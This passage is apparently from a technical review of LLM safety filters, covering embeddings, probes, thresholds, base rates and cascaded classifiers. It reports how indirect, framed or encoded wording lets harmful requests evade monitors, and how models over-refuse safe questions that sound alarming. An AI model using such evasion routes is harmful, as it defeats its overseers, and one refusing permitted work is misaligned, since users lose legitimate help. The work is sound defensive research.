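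| Model | Answered the dangerous question when it sounded innocent | Refused the safe question when it sounded alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18% | 57% |

Models that refused few harmless requests usually answered many disguised dangerous ones, and vice versa. None of the 12 kept both error rates below 38%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length do worse, mainly because they refuse more harmless requests. The two Qwen3 models fit that description, but the DeepSeek models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless requests and answered most of the disguised dangerous ones.

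An answer is labeled as equally dangerous whoever asks, which is debatable if the user really does train pharmacists. People also found it hard to judge danger. When three annotators rated the harmfulness of 100 answers from 1 to 5, their scores were within one point of each other only 61% of the time.

These experiments tested models that answer queries rather than embedding filters, but one further experiment comes close to testing a filter. Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of a Qwen model, using only requests whose wording and outcome agreed, and tested it on requests where they conflicted. The classifier did poorly with hidden states from the early layers, almost perfectly with those from the middle layers, and worse again with those from layers towards the end. A developer who builds regions from hidden states should therefore compare several layers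 before settling on the last.

The near-perfect result may reflect the type of question asked rather than an understanding of consequences. The dangerous questions ask for instructions, whereas the safe ones typically ask about laws, ethics or penalties. A classifier that only recognised legal questions would also do well on the conflicting requests. Safe questions that ask for instructions, such as how to fit a lock, would be a harder test.

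### Harmful requests in neutral words

The opposite error occurs when a harmful request's mild wording places it too far from the stored examples. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) compared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts.

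Seven filters instead flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. One of them uses a contrastive score, which is the cosine similarity of the query's hidden state to the mean hidden state of 100 harmful prompts, minus its similarity to the mean of 100 harmless ones. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary queries, this filter caught 87% of the blunt versions but 44% of the indirect ones. It caught only 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered, compared with 66% of those the model refused. Its AUROC on the indirect versions was still 0.83, which barely reflects how many it missed at this threshold.

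A model can still give a harmful answer when a request is worded indirectly. Karne tested this by grading the answers against the original request. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, two separate graders both found at least one answer harmful.

One possible cause is that classifiers learn to treat openness about a harmful aim as a sign of harm. Qwen3Guard, a language-model classifier, appears to have done so. Karne calculated the average change in its internal activity from indirect to blunt wording, then added that change while it processed indirect requests. Among requests the answering model would answer, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. A prototype built from openly harmful examples could have the same bias.

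Training a classifier to miss fewer harmful requests can make it flag more harmless ones, and the reverse. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of harmful requests, which raised its detection rate on answered requests from 24% to 98% but also raised false alarms. Adding harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench, the usual remedy, eliminated the gains on outside benchmarks because the classifier learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. Adding harmless requests written in the same range of wordings worked better, with 89% detection and an improvement that carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks. Hard negatives for an encoder may also need to match the harmful examples in wording, so that blunt and indirect phrasing both appear under each label.

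### Identical text from users with different aims

In every pair so far, the two texts differ, so a better encoder could in principle separate them. No encoder can do so when the texts are the same:

1. The filter receives only the text of the query.
2. The encoder gives identical texts identical embeddings.
3. Users with different aims can send identical text.

If two users send the same query, one with a harmless purpose and one with a harmful purpose, their queries have the same embedding and therefore the same distance to every example, prototype and region. Any threshold flags both or neither. Contrastive training can move the shared embedding but can't give the two users different ones. The same limit applies to a language-model classifier that receives only the query, since it has no more information about the user than the encoder has.

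Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, illustrates the third premise. It uses the example of 1,000 users who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, but a few may mean harm. Anthropic concludes that the model's decision is more like a policy for everyone who might send the message than a choice about one person.

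That decision can be written as a formula. Let p be the share of senders who mean harm, H the harm that an answer to one of them would add, and C the cost of refusing one of the others. Refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

If H is 999 times C, the model should refuse once more than 1 sender in 1,000 means harm. Distance can help to estimate p, because queries in some regions may come from harmful users more often than queries in others. But identical queries have the same distance, so the model can't use it to tell which of 1,000 users who sent the same text is dangerous.

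A model can respond differently even to identical text. *RAW* (2026) matches refused queries in real chat logs with similar ones that the model did not refuse. One match is an exact duplicate, with a cosine of 1.00, sent to the same version of GPT-4 Turbo in the same month. Both queries came from the same internet address, so one person probably tried twice. A filter meant to predict refusals would have to give both attempts the same score.

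#### Judging the request instead of the aim

One reply is that a policy needn't depend on users' aims. If a company decides that nobody should get instructions for making a nerve agent, the filter only has to detect requests for them, and two users who send the same text should get the same treatment.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how a model can go wrong by judging a user's aims. They gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to judge its own output, withheld the details even for the engineering-style prompt and offered general safety guidance. In a controlled comparison on ChatGPT prompts, this kind of training made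 answers to ambiguous requests safer, while safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

A filter could follow the same policy by routing flagged queries to a more limited answer, much as Fei and colleagues' school filter does with borderline queries. But general answers aren't always safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models. For the ambiguous versions, answers that stayed on the risky topic but left out the steps were often still unsafe, because they could reveal weak points or useful strategies. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often.

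Uppaal and colleagues also measured how often a model was safe on all three versions of a task, which the average across prompts doesn't show. A model that is safe on 90% of each kind of prompt could be safe on all three versions of 90% of the tasks if its failures fall on the same tasks, but of only 70% if they fall on different ones. In their tests, this stricter measure was consistently lower than the average and separated the models more clearly. A developer could score a query filter on the same tasks, counting a task as correct only if the filter flags the malicious version and passes the harmless one.

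#### Encoding more than the query

Another reply is to give the filter more information, so that the first premise no longer holds. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a language model classify each query together with a scenario that explains the user's situation, and label it "ambiguous" if the intent is still unclear. An embedding filter can similarly encode the conversation so far, which made JDPI more accurate, or the model's response, as PROOD does. If it encodes the conversation, the same last message will usually have different embeddings after different conversations.

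The relevant messages may be in an earlier conversation. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that searches for related earlier queries and has a language model judge them together. With every judge model tested, the defence caught more harmful cases when it used a small encoder trained to match queries by intent than when it used much larger general-purpose encoders. A company using such a defence has to store and search its users' past queries, which some users may not accept.

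More context helps only as far as it is true. Anthropic notes that its model usually can't verify what users say about themselves. It adds that an unverified reason can still make a harmless reading more or less likely, and that a user who lies takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. An embedding filter can't verify such claims either. Ahmed and colleagues found that presenting a harmful request as research or education moved its embedding away from the harmful examples and into the area between them and the harmless ones. A genuine researcher's explanation could move a query in the same direction.

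## Thresholds, false alarms and unfamiliar queries

A developer normally sets a filter's threshold using held-out data, which are labelled queries not used to build the filter. The reference examples are unsuitable because each has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, which makes it look far easier to recognise than a new query. The developer scores the held-out safe queries, decides what share of them the filter may flag, and sets the threshold to match. With 10,000 safe queries and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score. The developer then uses the held-out risky queries to estimate how many the filter will miss at that threshold.

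Checking that a filter meets a strict limit on false alarms takes a lot of data. If a filter flags none of 2,000 safe queries, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.15%, because a filter with that rate would flag none of 2,000 about one time in twenty. On a service with a million queries a day, that rate would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day.

Instead of fixing the false-alarm rate, a developer can put a price on each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind for filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their filters are probes, small classifiers that use Gemini's hidden states. On held-out data, they chose the threshold with the lowest value of

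(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counts as much as ten of missed attacks. Suppose one threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary queries and misses 12% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1% and misses 6%. The higher threshold scores (10 + 60)/55 = 1.27 and the lower one scores (50 + 30)/55 = 1.45. The lower score is better, so the developer keeps the higher threshold, though it misses twice as many attacks. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms this heavily because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

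### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 queries arrive and 100 of them are risky. A filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 95 of the risky queries and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 1.9% of the 5,090 flagged queries are risky. If the false-alarm rate drops to 0.5% and the detection rate stays the same, the filter flags about 500 safe queries, and 16% of flagged queries are risky. For half of the flagged queries to be risky, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

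In general, if π is the share of queries that are risky, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to two detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the first detector's alerts would be correct but only 13% of the second's, because the second's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

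The best threshold also depends on the mix of queries used to tune it. Ahmed and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest F1, but about half of the queries in their data are harmful. F1 depends partly on the share of flagged queries that are harmful, so the best threshold on such data will be too low for traffic with few harmful queries.

### Reflex-Guard's results

Reflex-Guard, a filter by Ahmed and colleagues, has rates close to the 95% and 5% in the example. They collected 30,568 prompts, 15,568 of them harmful, and trained seven classifiers on 26,000 of the prompts. The harmful training prompts all came from one collection, and the harmful test prompts came from three others, including one in Bengali. The safe prompts for training and testing came from a single set of general instructions.

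At the default threshold of 0.25, the best classifier, HistGradientBoosting, caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 44.7 milliseconds per query. LightGBM caught 95.8% and took 37.6 milliseconds. The paper's abstract pairs HistGradientBoosting's detection rate with LightGBM's time. Neither time includes overheads such as converting data. With those included, LightGBM averaged about 55 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of queries took about 285 milliseconds or more.

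The paper's false-alarm figures contradict each other. HistGradientBoosting's precision implies that it flagged about 5% or 6% of safe prompts at the default threshold, but the paper later reports that no safe test prompt scored above 0.027, which would mean it flagged none. If the 5% or 6% rate is right and 1 query in 1,000 is risky, at most about 2% of the queries Reflex-Guard flags would actually be risky.

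### Queries unlike the training data

Ahmed and colleagues also tested three kinds of disguised request that were absent from the training data.

| Disguise | Prompts | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless characters added to the request | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Encoded text, after decoding | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Request set in an innocent-looking frame | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

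Without the decoding step, the filter caught only 7% of the encoded prompts, and their average score fell to 0.09. Decoding takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and mattered far more here than the choice of classifier.

The framed requests all scored low, so a small change in the threshold made a large difference. The filter caught all of them at 0.03, 58% at 0.05 and none at 0.07. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only when a query contains such a frame. They report that 0.03 caused no false alarms among the 2,000 safe test prompts, but that result depends on the doubtful claim that none scored above 0.027. They also chose 0.03 after seeing the 60 prompts it was meant to catch. A fairer test would include new framed requests, as well as harmless queries with the same framing, since the lower threshold would apply to them too.

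Length alone can make a query unfamiliar. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a request was surrounded by large amounts of code. Each probe kept the threshold chosen on short prompts. The probes differ mainly in how they combine information across tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
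|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

All four did fairly well on short prompts, so a test on short prompts alone would not have revealed the problem. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because among so many tokens a few will probably score high by accident. The probe in the last row avoids both problems, but it still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Reflex-Guard also averages its token vectors, so it probably has trouble with a short request inside a long document.

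### When the encoder, language or users change

A filter can also fail when its developer updates the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that keep their old threshold after such an update. It counts a probe as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. AUROC can fail to show this damage because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

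For example, suppose safe queries have an average score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and their scores follow a bell curve. A threshold of 0.616 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an update adds 0.05 to every query's score, the order of the queries and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate at the same threshold rises to about 9%.

Because of anisotropy, a cosine threshold chosen for one encoder rarely works for another. A developer who changes encoders has to re-embed the reference examples and the held-out queries, then set the threshold again. The developer should therefore keep the original texts of the reference examples as well as their embeddings.

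Stored queries help less when the language or the users change, because the new traffic no longer resembles them. At a hospital or a computer security firm, everyday questions lie closer to sensitive topics than they do in general conversation, and estimating how many of them the filter will flag requires labelled queries from those users. JDPI, the prototype filter, flagged an average of 33% of benign texts when Qiu and Li moved it to another collection without resetting it.

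The share of queries that a filter blocks is easy to monitor, but it doesn't measure how often the filter is wrong. The share could double because an attack has begun or because a new group of harmless users has arrived. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, recommends using labelled examples to measure errors. The filter's developers also compare the active policy with a "shadow" policy, which scores the same traffic without blocking anything, and investigate queries on which the two disagree.

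Labelling a random sample of traffic is a good way to estimate how often the filter raises false alarms, but a poor way to estimate how many risky queries it misses. In the example with 100,000 queries, the filter lets 94,910 through, and 5 of them are risky. Someone who read a random 1,000 of the queries let through would have about a 5% chance of finding a risky one. To estimate the detection rate, a developer has to test the filter on queries already known to be risky, which may not resemble the ones it misses.

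### Adding examples without retraining

A developer can extend a nearest-example filter to cover a new kind of risky query by embedding a few examples and adding them to the reference set. The filter then flags similar queries without any training. Deleting a mislabelled example is just as easy. The developer should recheck the threshold after each batch of additions, because new examples can also increase false alarms.

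Prototypes need more care, because adding 20 examples to a group of 1,000 moves the mean only about 2% of the way towards the new examples. An unfamiliar kind of query therefore needs its own prototype. A linear classifier has to be refitted, but this is quick if the encoder stays the same.

Some commercial products let customers edit topics without doing any machine learning themselves. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* compares each query with lists of allowed and denied phrases. By default, it blocks a query if its cosine similarity to any denied phrase is at least 0.65, or if its similarity to every allowed phrase is below 0.65. Customers can change both thresholds and use encoders from OpenAI, Mistral or Microsoft's Azure service. The documentation lists the same default thresholds for all these encoders, although each encoder may need different ones. WSO2 advises customers to adjust the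 threshold after watching how the filter behaves, and has an option to show the matched phrase and its score.

Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* comes with 14 categories, and customers can describe up to 20 topics of their own. A classifier scores each query against each description, and customers write rules that block or log queries based on the score. Cloudflare advises customers to describe what a user wants, not just the subject. In its example, "financial advice" also matches a remark that the finance team has finished a report, but "seeking financial advice" doesn't. Cloudflare gives no error rates for either wording.

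### Sending flagged queries to a second check

A filter can be useful even if 98% of its flags are wrong, as long as a flag only sends the query to a slower, more accurate check. In the example, the filter would send 5,090 queries to this check. If the check detects 95% of risky queries and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, it flags about 90 of the 95 risky queries it receives and 50 of the 4,995 safe ones. The share of flagged queries that are actually risky rises from 1.9% to 64%, while the overall detection rate falls from 95% to 90%. If the filter takes 37.6 milliseconds and the second check takes 255, as Llama Guard 2 does, the average delay per query is 37.6 + 0.0509 × 255, or about 51 milliseconds.

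The calculation assumes that the second check works as well on queries that fooled the filter as on any others. Two checks with similar weaknesses would do worse than it predicts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model's hidden states and a separate language-model classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two such classifiers did, so they make a better pair. A probe is also fast, taking under 1 millisecond in *Safety Beyond the Interface*.

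Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe paired with a classifier on Anthropic's real traffic in December 2025, in shadow mode. The system targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those refusals were right, but even if all were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%.

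Anthropic's earlier system refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations (0.38%) and increased computation by 23.7%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The new system used about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that checks every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they tested, because testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They found two in 226,000 attempts on the single large classifier, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

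Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of queries that scored between them. This combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed Google's use of probes in Gemini.

OpenAI's first check is closer to a topic filter. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, a fast classifier decides only whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a larger model checks the answer and blocks it if it is too dangerous. Every harmless security question therefore gets a second check, but none is refused just because of its subject. In six hours of expert work, the UK's AI Security Institute still found a technique that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem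 kept the institute from verifying the final version.

### Refusals and partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* describes a 2025 experiment on how people judge different refusals, in which 480 participants rated 3,840 answers. Each participant read neutral questions, such as a request for classic jokes, and was told to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered related information, a partial answer and a full answer. The partial answer gave general information but no usable details, and did not mention that anything was missing.

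Participants preferred full answers, even when playing someone with a malicious motive, followed by partial answers. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The assigned motive barely affected the ratings, and whether the answer matched the participant's expectations affected them most. Yet the nine language models in the study gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal.

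These ratings measure satisfaction, which is a poor guide to safety when people also like full answers to malicious requests. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers on a risky topic can still be unsafe. Partial answers may also mislead users, who can't tell that the model has held something back. The participants were all in the United States, saw only single exchanges and may not have kept to their assigned roles. The result still matters for a filter that mostly flags harmless queries, because a partial answer may give those users what they need.

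### Acting on an account

A company can also act on the account that sent a query. OpenAI may review an account that reaches a set level of cyber risk, limit what it can do, ask its owner to apply for verified access, or ban it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk, in which the model refuses most security requests that could be used for either attack or defence. The base rate is one reason to treat these accounts differently. If 1 in 10 of their queries is risky instead of 1 in 1,000, 68% of the flags from the filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate are correct.

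OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. The chance that a harmless user is flagged also rises with each query. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 5%, someone who sends 100 safe queries has a 99% chance of at least one flag, compared with 5% at a rate of 0.05%. A company that restricted accounts after a single flag would therefore mostly restrict its heaviest users, unless its false-alarm rate were very low.
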